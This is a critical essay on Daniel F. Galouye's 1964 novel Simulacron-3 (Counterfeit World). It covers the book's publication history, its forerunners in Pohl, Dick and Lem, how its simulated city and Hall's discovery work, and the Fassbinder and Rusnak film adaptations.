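# Simulacron-3: Daniel F. Galouye's novel of a simulated world that discovers it is simulated

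## The book, its author and the stories before it

*Simulacron-3*, known in Britain as *Counterfeit World*, is a 1964 science fiction novel by the American writer Daniel F. Galouye. Its hero, Douglas Hall, works for a company that simulates a city of conscious people on a computer to study public opinion without polling anyone. He discovers that his own world is also a simulation, run for the same purpose, and readers remember the book mainly for that discovery. SFScope's *Daniel F. Galouye is this year’s Cordwainer Smith Rediscovery Award Recipient* (2007) places it among the earliest stories of a computer-simulated world whose inhabitants don't realize where they are, decades before the film *The Matrix*. Two screen adaptations, a 1973 West German television film and *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999), have helped keep the book known.

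The idea Hall arrives at is now called the simulation hypothesis, the claim that the world we live in is a computer simulation. Galouye wrote the novel as a thriller, though his characters talk a fair amount of philosophy. By then he had published magazine stories for twelve years and written two novels.

### A newspaperman and his closed worlds

Galouye came from New Orleans and died there in 1976, aged 56. He took a degree at Louisiana State University, served in the Navy from 1942 to 1946, and then went straight to a local newspaper, the *States-Item*. He started as a reporter, became a copy editor, moved to the editorial department in 1956 and ended as its associate editor. Accounts of his war service differ. SFScope describes him as a bomber pilot who was severely injured in a crash landing, while SF Encyclopedia's *Galouye, Daniel F* describes him as a naval test pilot. SFScope attributes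 his early death to his injuries. According to SF Encyclopedia, the injuries troubled him more as the years passed, forced him to retire in 1967 and limited his writing career.

Galouye wrote fiction while working at the newspaper. His first story, "Rebirth", appeared in the magazine *Imagination* in March 1952, and several dozen others followed over the next decade or so, two of them under the name Louis G. Daniels. Black Gate's *Amazing Stories, July 1964* points out, with some affection for the magazines, that many of his stories appeared in ones that readers of the time thought second-rate. He also wrote five novels, three of them by expanding or joining earlier magazine stories. *Simulacron-3* seems to have had no earlier magazine version.

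Galouye's novels of the 1960s share what SF Encyclopedia describes as an interest in worlds where something controls and restricts the inhabitants' perception of reality, and where the world itself may be an arbitrary construct. The clearest example before *Simulacron-3* is his first novel, *Dark Universe* (1961). Long after a nuclear war, the descendants of people who took shelter underground live in complete darkness and have no idea what seeing is. They find their way by listening to the echoes of clicking stones. "Light" is their religious word for something holy that their ancestors lost, and the young hero, Jared, sets out to find it without knowing what it is. Galouye limits readers to Jared's perceptions, so they have to work out from sounds, smells and warmth what is in the cave.

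Much of *Simulacron-3* is already in *Dark Universe*. The characters' senses work well enough, but they can perceive only their immediate surroundings, and the hero has to infer from scraps of evidence that there is something more. The main difference is how the characters came to be confined. In *Dark Universe*, the darkness is the unplanned result of a war and the generations that followed, and it ends when people come out of the caves, an ending that SF Encyclopedia finds "somewhat anticlimactic". In *Simulacron-3*, the false world has owners, who built it for a reason and have an interest in keeping its people ignorant.

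*Dark Universe* was a finalist for the 1962 Hugo Award, the main prize that science fiction readers vote on, and lost to Robert Heinlein's *Stranger in a Strange Land*. It is still more popular than *Simulacron-3*, and SF Encyclopedia calls it probably Galouye's best. Boaz (2010) gave it 4.25 out of 5 in *Book Review*.

### Two titles and a long gap

In 1964, Victor Gollancz in London published the novel as *Counterfeit World*, a 159-page hardback priced at 15 shillings, and Bantam Books in New York published it as *Simulacron-3*, a 40-cent paperback. The American title is the name of the machine in the story, the company's third attempt at building one.

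The London hardback from Gollancz probably came out before the Bantam paperback, although most library-style descriptions of the book start from the Bantam. Author Wars' *Counterfeit World*, an entry in an online catalogue of editions, lists the Gollancz hardback as the first edition and the American one as a later release. SF Encyclopedia likewise treats *Simulacron-3* as the variant title. The Bantam copies are dated July 1964, but neither catalogue gives a month for Gollancz, so the only evidence for the order is how the cataloguers list the editions.

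For most of four decades, the novel was easier to find in Europe than in the United States, where Galouye wrote it. In Britain, a book club edition appeared in 1965, followed by paperbacks from Sphere in 1970 and Hamlyn in 1983. There were French editions in 1968, 1977 and 1996. The 1965 German translation, which BookWyrm's *Editions of Simulacron-3* lists under the publisher Wilhelm Goldmann, was titled *Welt am Draht* ("World on a Wire"), as was Rainer Werner Fassbinder's television film. In the United States, the catalogues list no edition between the Bantam paperback and an ebook of 2002. Switchel Philosopher's *Simulacron-3* (2019) is a blog post by an American who read the book as a boy in the 1960s and had to hunt for a used copy when he wanted it again. A new American paperback came only in 2011, and an ebook is on sale today.

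Reviews from 1964 and 1965 are hard to trace, and no critic's verdict on *Simulacron-3* from those years has turned up. Reviewers already knew Galouye from his two earlier novels, and his reputation rested on the first, *Dark Universe*. The Spectator's *Science Fiction Spring* (1963) reviewed its British edition alongside Heinlein's *Orphans of the Sky* and J. G. Ballard's *The Drowned World*. His second novel, *Lords of the Psychon* (1963), was reviewed in the American science fiction magazines. According to Classics of Science Fiction's *Lords of the Psychon by Daniel F. Galouye* (2021), the reviewer Schuyler Miller praised it but thought *Dark Universe* the standout.

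The science fiction writer Mike Resnick, an admirer, contributed a good deal to the later revival. He reviewed *Simulacron-3* in *The Magazine of Fantasy & Science Fiction* in 1997. In 2007, he and three other judges gave Galouye the Cordwainer Smith Rediscovery Award, a prize for dead writers whose work deserves new readers. He then wrote an afterword for the 2011 reprint, according to Open Library's *An edition of Simulacron-3 (1964)*.

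Present-day opinion of the novel is favourable but measured. Black Gate's reviewer counts it with *Dark Universe* as one of at least two Galouye novels "very well worth reading". SF Encyclopedia finds it particularly interesting for its treatment of worlds as constructs, but says Galouye's career never fulfilled its early promise. The same entry calls the novel "in a sense" a book-length reworking of a Frederik Pohl story, since both concern artificial worlds built for market research. The comparison is fair as to the worlds' purpose, but the two works differ greatly in how the false world is made, and most of Galouye's originality lies in that difference.

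### Earlier false worlds

Pohl's story is "The Tunnel under the World", from the January 1955 issue of the magazine *Galaxy*. Guy Burckhardt, an ordinary resident of a small town, wakes on the morning of June 15 from a dream of an explosion. The next morning it is June 15 again. Throughout the day he encounters advertisements for brands he has never heard of, and these change each time the date repeats. He eventually learns that the explosion was real and killed everyone in town. An advertising man has since rebuilt the town as a tiny scale model and copied the minds of the dead into machinery. Every night his staff erase the townspeople's memory of the day so that they can try another campaign on the same people the next morning. The model stands on a table, and Burckhardt reaches the table's edge when he finds his way out of town.

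In Philip K. Dick's novel *Time Out of Joint* (1959), Ragle Gumm believes that he lives in an American suburb in 1959, where he supports himself by winning the same newspaper puzzle every day. Then his surroundings start to break down, and a soft-drink stand dissolves in front of him, leaving a slip of paper with the words "soft-drink stand" on it. The year is really 1998, Earth is at war with settlers on the Moon, and Gumm's puzzle answers predict where the next missiles will land. The authorities have built a town around him so that he can keep making these predictions without the strain of knowing what they are for. The novel involves no machine minds. Despite the dissolving stand, the town and its people are physical, and Gumm, who has the brain he was born with, escapes by road.

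The closest forerunner to Galouye's novel is a story Stanislaw Lem published in Polish in 1961, one of the reminiscences of his space traveller Ijon Tichy. Tichy visits a Professor Corcoran, who keeps a set of iron boxes in his laboratory. Each box contains an electronic brain, connected by cables to a store of recorded sights, sounds, smells and touches. The brain experiences these signals as a life and believes it is a human being with a body and a past. Unlike Pohl's story, Lem's has no physical town, not even a miniature one. Corcoran concedes that he and Tichy may themselves be boxes on some other professor's shelf.

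Galouye goes further than all of these by having the computer produce everything. Pohl's characters live in a physical model town, and Lem gives each mind its own box, with the world piped in from elsewhere. The simulator in *Simulacron-3* calculates the streets and the people together, as parts of one process. Its people have no physical brains, unlike the brain in a vat that philosophers often discuss, which is a living brain receiving false signals through wires. This changes what escape could mean. Burckhardt can walk to the edge of the table and Gumm can drive out of town, but a simulated person has no body outside the simulation.

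It also gives the machine a practical use that Corcoran's boxes would hardly have. Galouye's city has 10,000 inhabitants, according to Switchel Philosopher's summary, and they all live in it together. A company that wants to replace opinion polls would need them to talk to one another, pick up each other's opinions and react to events as a crowd, and in a shared city they can.

Galouye's other addition is a plot in which Hall, who helps to run a simulated city, is himself one of the simulated people in a larger one. Lem had this idea first, but in his story it is only a possibility that two men discuss in a laboratory. Galouye makes it a fact that Hall has to establish from evidence and then live with. He also gives the people in the world above the same kind of dull commercial motive that Hall's own employers have, so Hall cannot easily complain of what they do to him without condemning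 his own work. Burckhardt and Gumm do not have this difficulty, because both are simply victims.

Galouye left no known statement about where he got the idea, so how much he took from his predecessors can only be inferred. He very likely knew Pohl's story. *Galaxy* published Galouye's work in September and October 1954 and in August 1955, on either side of the issue that carried Pohl's story, and Pohl later chose one of Galouye's stories for a 1959 anthology. Galouye is unlikely to have drawn on Lem, because the Corcoran story did not reach English readers until long after 1964. SF Encyclopedia's phrase about a reworking describes a resemblance.

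A real company, the Simulmatics Corporation, also sold simulations of voters. American social scientists founded it in 1959 to predict people's behaviour by combining computers, behavioural science and personal data, according to *History Does Not Compute*, Kramer's review of Jill Lepore's history of the firm. Hachette, one of Lepore's publishers, names John Kennedy's presidential campaign among the company's clients. Galouye, a newspaper editorialist, might well have heard of such a firm by 1964, but no known source shows that he had.

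## How the simulated city works and how Hall learns the truth

A LibraryThing reviewer says the Simulmatics Corporation's claims prompted the novel, but gives no evidence. In the story, simulated opinion has to compete with a polling industry. In 2034, pollsters, officially "Certified Reaction Monitors", interrupt people all day with questions on every subject, and anyone they approach must by law stop and answer. Hardly anyone likes this, but about a quarter of all jobs are connected with polling, as Switchel Philosopher reports from the 1964 paperback. The government fears unemployment and listens to the pollsters' union, so it won't change the system.

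### What the machine is for

Hall's employer, Reactions, Inc. (REIN), wants to make pollsters unnecessary. Its chief engineer, Hannon Fuller, has invented what the book calls a "total environment simulator". Speculiction's *Review of Simulacron-3 by Daniel Galouye* (2016) describes the customers as companies that want to advertise and sell more effectively. Polls record what people say when stopped on their way to work. The simulator would show these companies how people behave, without anyone outside it having to answer questions. REIN tests the simulated people instead, and a LibraryThing reviewer calls some of the tests in the book "cruel and inhumane".

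Horace P. Siskin, who owns the firm, wants to use the machine to gain political power. According to Yoke (2019), in *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye*, he wants Hall to change the programming so that the results show Siskin to be the perfect man for president. A LibraryThing reviewer instead describes a search for guaranteed ways to win elections, which would lead to a one-party state. The first plan is propaganda and would work only if the public trusted the machine, but Siskin could carry out the second in secret by testing speeches and promises on the simulated voters before using them on real ones. Hall pretends to cooperate while he prepares to expose Siskin, but Siskin's side finds out, and Hall eventually loses his job.

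The pollsters have the most to lose, and they riot against REIN when they see that the simulator will put them out of work. Hall has enemies on both sides, because he opposes his employer's plans for the machine and the crowd outside wants it gone altogether. This matters for the mystery because almost every bad thing that happens to him could be the work of somebody in his own world.

### Watching, entering and editing the city

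A line from the novel, quoted by a LibraryThing reviewer, describes the people in the simulated city as "the surge of biasing impulses in simulectronic circuits". "Simulectronic" is the book's word for the technology. Each simulated person is a pattern of electrical activity in the computer, but is as fully conscious as anyone outside it. They have jobs and opinions, and they believe their city is an ordinary one. Galouye doesn't explain how circuits could produce a mind. He says little about the hardware, and another LibraryThing reviewer thinks that is why the book has dated so little.

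Operators can see the city through the eyes of an inhabitant, who is unaware of it. They can also enter by projection, linking their own mind to a body inside the simulation and walking around as if they lived there. When Hall does this, he arrives in a phone booth.

Both methods give the operators only a limited view of a city where 10,000 people are constantly talking to one another. An operator looking through one person's eyes sees only that person's surroundings, and a visitor eventually has to go home. So the operators also keep a contact unit, a simulated person who lives in the city permanently and reports on it. He has to know that his world is simulated to be a useful informant, which makes him the one inhabitant with a clear reason to want to leave and some idea of where to go.

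Now and then someone else in the city begins to realise it is simulated, and Hall has to decide whether to delete that person. Neighbours would still remember the deleted person, and papers would still carry the name, but these memories and papers are data in the same computer, so whoever runs it can change them too. If this is done properly, no sign remains that the person ever lived there. People and documents disappear around Hall in the same way.

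A mind can also go up a level, because the link that puts an operator's mind into a simulated body can carry a simulated mind the other way. In Yoke's account, a contact unit uses it to take over the body of one of Hall's assistants. He has no body outside the machine, so he has to take someone else's, and every escape upward in the book displaces another person.

### The case for a false world, and the case for paranoia

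Hall is a poor witness from the start. He is taking over a dead man's job and has just returned from an isolated cabin, where he was recovering from seizures apparently brought on by stress and overwork. Avery Collingsworth, his friend and former teacher, diagnoses him as paranoid, and for a good while this fits the evidence Hall has about as well as the true explanation does. Readers in 1964 probably doubted the diagnosis, since the back cover of the Bantam paperback gave the twist away, according to LibraryThing.

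Fuller's death comes first. He died in suspicious circumstances a week before the story begins, and Hall comes to believe that someone murdered him. Ordinary motives could explain a murder, since Fuller had built a machine that threatened an enormous number of jobs, and a very ambitious man had plans for it. So even if Hall is right, he has learned nothing yet about the nature of his world.

Morton Lynch, the firm's head of security and a close friend of Fuller's, vanishes in front of Hall, and afterwards nobody else remembers him. Hall should expect this if operators above have deleted Lynch and rewritten everyone else's memory, but also if he imagined Lynch. Asking more people can't help him, because both explanations predict the same answers. At this point Collingsworth has the stronger argument, because his account requires only one sick man with a known history of seizures, while the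 alternative requires a whole false world.

Hall has a reason to take the alternative seriously that most people in his position would lack. He runs a machine whose operators can do to a simulated person exactly what seems to have happened to Lynch, so he knows it is possible. But his job might also cause this kind of delusion. One LibraryThing reviewer wonders whether something is wrong with Hall's world or whether wielding "god-like powers" every day has made him begin to lose touch with reality. The same doubt applies later, when a woman vanishes from a locked apartment.

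Fuller also left a clue based on one of Zeno's paradoxes. Zeno of Elea, a Greek philosopher of the fifth century BC, argued that motion is impossible. In his best-known example, a fast runner gives a slow one a head start. By the time the fast runner reaches the slow one's starting point, the slow one has moved a little further on. The fast runner must then cover that distance, while the slow one moves ahead again, and so on without end. Zeno concluded that the movement we see is an illusion. His conclusion suits a simulated city well, because a man crossing the street there is only a change in some circuits, and nothing physically moves across a street.

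Fuller's clue is better evidence than Lynch's disappearance in one respect, because Fuller had worked out the truth before Hall and had not told him. If two people separately reach the same odd conclusion, the illness of one of them is not enough to explain it. But Hall has to interpret the clue, and paranoid people do find hidden messages in a dead man's papers. Collingsworth would hardly have changed his diagnosis on hearing about it.

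Hall has seizures in which he momentarily blacks out. LibraryThing explains that these occur when the operator in the world above connects to his perceptions and reads his thoughts, much as Hall does with his own simulated people. At first the blackouts seem the best reason to distrust Hall, since a man who has them may misremember who was standing next to him, but they turn out to be part of the evidence that his world is simulated. He can't tell this from the blackouts themselves, because a blackout feels the same whatever causes it.

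Hall then faces attempts on his life, including an aircar crash that almost kills him. These are weak evidence for either theory, because the pollsters and Siskin both have reasons to want him out of the way, and the crash could have been an accident.

The contact unit's escape does the most damage to the paranoia theory. A man comes out of the simulator in the assistant's body and says that Hall's world is simulated too. His word alone is weak evidence, since he grew up in a computer and has only just arrived, and a defender of Collingsworth's diagnosis could say that the assistant has had a breakdown of his own. His presence is stronger evidence. If a mind from the simulator can occupy a body in Hall's world, a mind from a world above could do so too, and anyone Hall deals with might be a visitor. The escape also undermines Hall's most natural reply, that he can simply tell he is real,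 because the simulated people were just as sure that they were.

Hall reasons that since his firm needed an informant inside its city, the operators above probably have one in his. He starts looking for that person, but before he gets far, Collingsworth is dead and the police want Hall for killing both him and Fuller. Nobody has refuted Collingsworth's diagnosis, but Hall's fears are now accurate, at least as far as the police are concerned. Thomcat (2022), a reader who reviewed the book, admires how smoothly Galouye handles the difference between worry about being watched and actual paranoia.

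Hall knows Jinx as Fuller's daughter, remembers her as a girl of fifteen and has fallen in love with her. She settles the matter when she finds him on the run and tells him that she is really a projection from the world above. He is an electronic counterpart of the man who operates his world, another Douglas Hall, whom she once loved and who has become a sadist. She says the two men are identical in body but not in mind.

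Jinx's account is again testimony, and Hall badly wants to believe her, but it explains a great deal. If Collingsworth's theory is right, Hall invented Lynch, misread an accident, found a meaning in Fuller's clue that wasn't there, and then happened to meet two people who shared his delusion. Jinx explains all of this with a technology Hall already uses at work, so by now he would need a good reason not to accept her account.

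### Why the operators intervene

Thomcat observes that most stories about simulated worlds are weak on why anyone would build one, and finds the forecasting of political attitudes a better reason than most. This reason also helps explain why Hall's country obliges its citizens to answer pollsters' questions and employs a quarter of its workforce in asking them, which at first looks like plain satire. According to Switchel Philosopher, the people above created this world and filled it with pollsters to study its inhabitants. On that account, the pollsters collect the operators' data. The union and the fear of unemployment protect the polling effectively, and nobody in Hall's world has to know what it is for.

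REIN's simulator would destroy this arrangement. If Hall's world could get its opinions from a machine, it would stop sending out pollsters, and the operators would lose the answers they built it to get. That gives them a reason to stop the project even if nobody at REIN suspects the truth. Yoke reports that once Hall knows his world is a simulation, he understands that the operator will have to end it. Discovery would also threaten the forecasts, because people who know that someone is studying them are unlikely to react as they did before, and forecasts based on their reactions would be much less useful.

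The operators start with individuals. They kill Fuller, who had worked out the truth, and remove his friend Lynch. They also set off the pollsters' riots, and because the pollsters have good reasons of their own to riot, nobody would look for another cause. When Hall begins to understand, they try to kill him. Shutting the world down would destroy everything they had put into it, and they begin to do so only after all this has failed to stop the simulator.

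The operators can make a man vanish, but a crashing aircar leaves a body and an explanation, so they don't have to change anyone's memory afterwards. When Lynch vanished, they had to change the memories of everyone who knew him, and they failed to change Hall's, so he started asking questions. The man in charge is also a sadist who can read Hall's thoughts, and he may prefer not to kill Hall too quickly.

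Hall pictures the chief operator as a kind of god, all-powerful and perfectly safe in the data-processing department of a super-simulator, directing the creatures he has made. The passage, which LibraryThing quotes from the German translation, ends with the words "Deus Ex Machina", or "god from the machine", a phrase from the theatre, where a god lowered by a crane would resolve the plot. In Jinx's less grand account, the operator is a man with Hall's own face, and other people from his world can oppose him. She has entered the simulation to keep him from switching it off.

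### The exchange of the two Halls

Hall works out the day his world will probably be erased and urges Jinx to leave before then. She refuses, though she presumably risks dying if she is still connected when the world ends. Her refusal is the best evidence Hall gets that she means what she says. He eventually saves his world but suffers a fatal wound.

Hall then wakes up in Jinx's world. She has used the link between the worlds to exchange the two men, putting the operator's mind into the simulated Hall's wounded body in time for him to die there. The simulated Hall's mind now has the operator's body, which is identical to the one he lost. The contact unit made the same kind of move earlier, and again somebody else suffers for it. Galouye makes this easier to accept by making the operator a sadist who was about to erase a world full of people, but Jinx still kills a man she used to love and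 gives his body to someone she prefers.

Galouye writes as if the man who wakes up is the same Hall. Hall tells the story himself, and his "I" continues through the exchange to the last line. Jinx seems to agree, since she treats the two men as different people even though their bodies match, and for her this one is Hall because of his mind. But Hall's mind was a pattern in a computer, and it now runs in a body that belonged to someone else. Hall has survived if the link moved his mind there, but if it only copied the pattern into the operator's brain and overwrote the original, he may have died in the simulation, and the man in Jinx's world is someone new who remembers being him. That man would also sincerely say "I", but his certainty would not prove that he is Hall, just as Hall's earlier certainty did not prove that his city was real.

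The other doubt is whether the world he wakes up in is real. In *Welt im Draht*, a German essay on simulation, Gendolla reads the novel as ending on the suspicion that this world too may be a simulation run from a higher one, and that one from another, without end. In his reading, Galouye can stop the series only by appealing to the infinite mind of God. Gendolla isn't entirely reliable on the book, because he calls its hero Stiller, the name used in Fassbinder's film. The closing words don't sound suspicious either. Hall draws Jinx close, and his narration ends, "I, too, was sure I should."

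Still, whether or not Hall dwells on it, it is reasonable to suspect that the new world is also simulated. His reasons for thinking he has reached the real world are that Jinx says so and that the place looks real. But his old world looked real too, and the new one is almost identical to it. Jinx seems honest, but she has only known her world from the inside, as Hall once knew his.

One of the few differences between the two worlds is their place names. Jinx tells Hall that she will miss the operator's romantic flair for exotic names, such as Pacific and Mediterranean. In the novel, these names from the reader's own maps belong to the simulated world.

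## What the two screen versions change

Both screen versions keep the outline of Galouye's story, including the hero's escape into another man's body. They change the purpose of the simulated city and the hero's evidence that his own world is simulated. The change in evidence matters more, because Hall in the novel never gets proof that would satisfy a determined sceptic.

### A forecasting institute in Paris

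*World on a Wire* is the only science fiction by the West German director Rainer Werner Fassbinder, who was 27 at the time and finished three other films the same year. His co-writer, Fritz Müller-Scherz, divided the novel into numbered scenes and soon saw that they wouldn't fit into 90 minutes, as he recalls in the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation's *WaD Presseheft*, a press kit for the restored film. A faithful version needed more than three hours, which, according to Harvard Film Archive's *World on a Wire by Rainer Werner Fassbinder*, only a television series could provide. The broadcaster WDR accepted two parts. Fassbinder shot them on 16 mm film in 44 days between January and March 1973, and the ARD network showed them on 14 and 16 October. Film Comment puts the budget at 900,000 Deutschmarks, then a little over $300,000, which was generous by Fassbinder's standards.

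Rather than build a city of the future, Fassbinder went to Paris. Müller-Scherz remembers new housing districts whose streets led nowhere and underground shopping arcades of a kind Germans did not yet know. The cameraman, Michael Ballhaus, says in the Los Angeles Times' *Indie Focus* (2011) that they filmed all the exteriors there because the buildings were the most modern of the time. Galouye's 2034 has aircars, but Fassbinder's version uses the cars and clothes of 1973, so its future looks like its viewers' present with something slightly wrong.

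The hero, now called Fred Stiller, works at the Institute for Cybernetics and Futurology. Its computer, Simulacron, contains more than 9,000 simulated people, whom the staff call "identity units". The press kit describes a machine for predicting social, economic and political developments, while Film Comment describes one that models what consumers will buy. The two purposes are compatible, because the institute's head, Siskins, wants to sell its research to industry. Forecasting replaces Galouye's polling, and the film seems to have no pollsters for the machine to put out of work. Galouye used the pollsters to explain why the people in the world above would want to stop Hall's simulator. Without them, the threat to Stiller comes mostly from the character of the operator, a second Fred Stiller whom power has driven mad.

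Fassbinder gives more attention to how the staff treat the simulated people. When one identity unit attempts suicide, Stiller's colleague Walfang deletes it to keep the simulation stable, before anyone has asked what was wrong. To find out, Stiller enters the simulation and questions Einstein, the contact unit. Einstein uses the open connection to switch his mind into Walfang's body. Once out, he tells Stiller that Stiller's world is simulated too.

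Stiller already has a reason to listen, because Günther Lause, the institute's head of security, has vanished in the middle of a conversation with him and nobody else remembers the man. Stiller then sees Lause on a routine visit to the simulation, which is possible only if Lause is made of data. But Stiller is the only witness to both events, so a colleague who thinks he invented Lause can say he invented the second sighting too. He eventually convinces Hahn, the institute's psychologist, but Hahn soon dies in an accident and Stiller becomes the suspect.

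### Mirrors, monitors and Stiller's eyes

A novelist can write that a street is simulated, but on film it looks like any other street. Fassbinder had no special effects to mark the difference, so he and the designer Kurt Raab filled the sets with mirrors, glass and video screens. Matthew Cheney, reviewing the film for Strange Horizons, points out that in some shots viewers cannot tell a reflection from its source, just as Stiller cannot tell a simulation from reality. Slant Magazine's *Rainer Werner Fassbinder’s World on a Wire on Criterion Blu-ray* likewise describes viewers who hardly know which side of the glass they are on.

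A mirror suits the story because a reflection can look perfect and still depend entirely on something outside the glass. Early in the film, the machine's inventor, Vollmer, holds a pocket mirror up to a visiting official and tells him, "You are nothing more than the image others have made of you." This is a familiar remark about society, but it is literally true in Vollmer's world, and he has probably discovered that.

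Entering the simulation requires a helmet and a closed-circuit video link. On one visit, Stiller is driving a truck, and the camera shows an empty street through the windscreen from his point of view. Then a message to come back flashes up in front of him. The street itself looks as real as the ones outside the institute, so viewers can't tell by looking whether Stiller's own world is real.

The operators watch the identity units on a wall of television screens, in ordinary black-and-white footage. Ed Halter, in Criterion's *World on a Wire*, treats this as the key to the film. He reads the simulator as Fassbinder's image of film and television, with the director as the programmer and the characters as identity units who carry out his instructions without knowing it. Stiller compares the units to people dancing on television. The first audience saw the operators' screens on their own televisions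 at home.

One detail of the production fits Halter's reading very well. Siskins comes to the computer room to see his simulated double, who is singing in a top hat. Karl-Heinz Vosgerau, who played Siskins, explains in the press kit that Fassbinder did not shoot this footage. It came from a 1971 television recording of a stage production in which Vosgerau had appeared, so the "simulated" Siskins is an old television programme. But Halter explains the look of the film better than he explains what is wrong with running the machine. An actor goes home after the performance, and a character on a screen feels nothing, whereas the unit whom Walfang deletes was desperate.

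Like Galouye, Fassbinder shows little interest in how circuits could produce a mind. When Stiller explains Simulacron to a room of journalists, the "Blue Danube" waltz nearly drowns him out. Slant Magazine interprets the music as a joke on the audience's wish for a mechanical explanation and as a reference to Stanley Kubrick's *2001*.

### The body in the last shot

The ending follows the novel closely. Eva, the counterpart of Jinx, comes from the world above and once loved the operator, who is that world's Stiller. She switches the two Stillers' minds, so the operator dies in an ambush meant for the simulated Stiller, who wakes up beside her.

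Some viewers have found this ending surprisingly happy for Fassbinder. Cheney replies that they have forgotten how it comes about. If the film's revelations are true, he argues, Stiller and Eva "have collaborated in a murder", and the final image is a dead body. He also doubts that Stiller deserves the rescue. Earlier in the film, a load of building material crushes a woman Stiller has just asked for a light. Stiller notices that a lighter has fallen from her coat, uses it and walks on, though he still believes that she was as real as he is.

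Cheney's charge applies more fairly to Eva than to Stiller, since she makes the switch. She could answer that the operator had arranged the ambush and that she was saving his victim. But Cheney is right about the effect of the last shot. Fassbinder shows the corpse, while in the novel, where the same killing happens, Hall narrates his new life and it is easy to overlook the man who died for it. Other critics leave the matter open. TCM's *World on a Wire* says the story may end happily or unhappily, "depending on your point of view". Croce, in *Rainer Werner Fassbinder's "World on a Wire"*, wonders whether the finale is another of the director's jokes or a sudden flash of romance.

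### Almost forty years out of sight

German television repeated the film once, three years after the first broadcast, and then it more or less disappeared. WDR had the original 16 mm material and some magnetic tapes, but no print that a cinema could project. When Juliane Lorenz, the head of the Rainer Werner Fassbinder Foundation, inspected the originals in 1993, the colours had faded towards red and yellow, and she had them copied at once. The full restoration followed in 2009, with Ballhaus supervising the picture, and the Berlin film festival showed the result on 14 February 2010 (Berlinale, *Welt am Draht*, 2010). The foundation calls this the film's first screening in a cinema, but MoMA (2010) mentions an earlier one at its own Fassbinder retrospective in New York in 1997. An American release came in 2011 and a Blu-ray in 2012. In January 2012 the director Jay Scheib staged *World of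 Wires*, a play adapted from Fassbinder's version, in New York.

Critics who saw the restored film noted its resemblance to *Tron*, *Blade Runner* and *The Matrix*. TCM warns that it may be presumptuous to claim the film influenced later science fiction, since so few people could see it. The remake is an exception because its makers had seen the film.

### The Thirteenth Floor and its visitors

Roland Emmerich, a German producer and director working in Hollywood, grew up with Fassbinder's version. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry on *The Thirteenth Floor* reports that he thought it better than the virtual-reality scripts he was receiving in 1994. Ballhaus had meanwhile secured the rights to the novel for a remake, but he never made it and passed the rights to Emmerich. Ballhaus was credited as an executive producer and later said that he regretted the result, which he thought lacked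 the quality and power of Fassbinder's film.

Josef Rusnak directed *The Thirteenth Floor* and wrote the script with Ravel Centeno-Rodriguez. The hero is Douglas Hall, as in the novel. Hannon Fuller, who in this version is both the inventor and the company's owner, has built a simulation of Los Angeles in 1937. Hall lives in the Los Angeles of 1999, which is also a simulation, run from the world of 2024.

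In *The Thirteenth Floor*, the simulated city of 1937 is a place for customers to visit, not a source of opinion polls, and at least one person in 2024 uses Hall's world, 1999 Los Angeles, in the same way. The film therefore loses the best-made part of Galouye's design, in which the operators' purpose explains a visible oddity of the simulated world, the pollsters on every corner. The film's Los Angeles has no such oddity to explain.

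The new purpose gives outsiders a strong reason to enter in person, and Rusnak shows what happens to the people whose bodies they take over. When Hall goes to 1937, he becomes a bank clerk, John Ferguson, and when he leaves, Ferguson finds himself in a hotel washroom with no idea how he got there. The same thing has been happening to Hall. David, the man in 2024 from whom Hall was copied, has been using Hall's body and has murdered Fuller. The evidence against Hall is strong enough that he begins to doubt his own innocence. In the novel, the blackouts mean that an operator is reading Hall's mind, but in the film the operator has been out in the city committing crimes, so Hall has to wonder about his guilt more than his sanity.

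Fuller's simulation also has no appointed contact unit. Fuller leaves a letter for Hall with Jerry Ashton, a bartender in the simulated 1937, who opens it and learns that he is simulated. He responds by trying to kill Hall. Ashton later reaches 1999 by accident. If a visitor dies inside a simulation, the mind of the person he was using wakes up in the visitor's body, a rule the film applies twice. Hall's colleague Whitney dies in a car crash while using Ashton, and Ashton wakes up in Whitney's body.

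At the end, a police detective, McBain, shoots David while David is using Hall's body to attack Jane, the film's version of Jinx. Hall then wakes up in 2024 in David's body. Cheney's complaint about Fassbinder's ending mostly does not apply here, because nobody has planned the exchange and the shot that kills David also saves Jane's life. However, it is very convenient that a death in one world sends a mind up to the next, and it is hard to see why it should. Galouye's switch is at least deliberate and requires somebody to operate the equipment.

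### Where the landscape stops

In his message, Fuller tells Hall to drive somewhere he would never think of going. When Hall does, the landscape beyond a certain point turns into a wireframe, the mesh of lines that computer artists draw before they add surfaces. He understands at once that his 1999 world is a simulation.

The wireframe is much better evidence than anything Hall has in the novel, where he has to interpret a clue about Zeno. It needs no interpretation and does not depend on anyone's honesty or memory, and Rusnak's Hall could take McBain to see it. The instruction to go somewhere out of character also makes sense, because the builders seem to have finished only the places where they expected people to go. An inhabitant can find the gap by doing something the builders did not predict.

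The edge makes Hall's world less believable, though. A large city brings in food and sends out lorries every day, so it is odd that only Fuller and Hall have driven far enough to find it. The edge also ends the uncertainty quickly. Galouye keeps Collingsworth's diagnosis plausible for most of the book, but a second witness to the wireframe would rule it out.

Rusnak may not have invented the idea for this scene. Yoke mentions no similar scene in the novel, but he covers the whole plot in a few paragraphs and could easily have left one out. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction notes that Rusnak echoes the scene one level down, in a trip to a half-built luxury hotel in the desert of 1937.

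Jane then tells Hall that his world is one of thousands, and the only one whose inhabitants have built a simulation of their own. The people of 2024 have never had to deal with this before, so she has come to take control of the company and shut the 1937 simulation down. Galouye's operators hesitate to erase a world they have invested heavily in, but the owners of thousands could more easily spare one. McBain, who has worked out what he is, asks Jane half in jest whether someone is going to unplug him. She says no, and he has to take her word for it.

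The film opens with Descartes' "I think, therefore I am", which *The Thirteenth Floor*, an online essay on the film, finds a little pompous, but the line suits the plot. Hall can still say it truthfully at the edge of the wireframe, because it establishes that he exists but not where.

Rusnak reshot the ending after test screenings, replacing an ambivalent one with Hall waking in a sunny 2024. Just as Jane begins to explain that world to him, the picture shrinks to a line of light and goes dark, like a monitor being switched off. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction takes this as a hint that the new world is also a simulation. The effect may be only a flourish, but Hall has not yet checked his new world for the wireframe that exposed his old one.

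| | *Simulacron-3* (1964) | *World on a Wire* (1973) | *The Thirteenth Floor* (1999) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the simulation | Opinion research | Forecasting society and consumer demand | A recreated past for visitors |
| Who knows | The contact unit by design; Fuller and Hall work it out | Einstein by design; Vollmer and Stiller work it out | Nobody by design; Fuller, Ashton, Hall and McBain find out |
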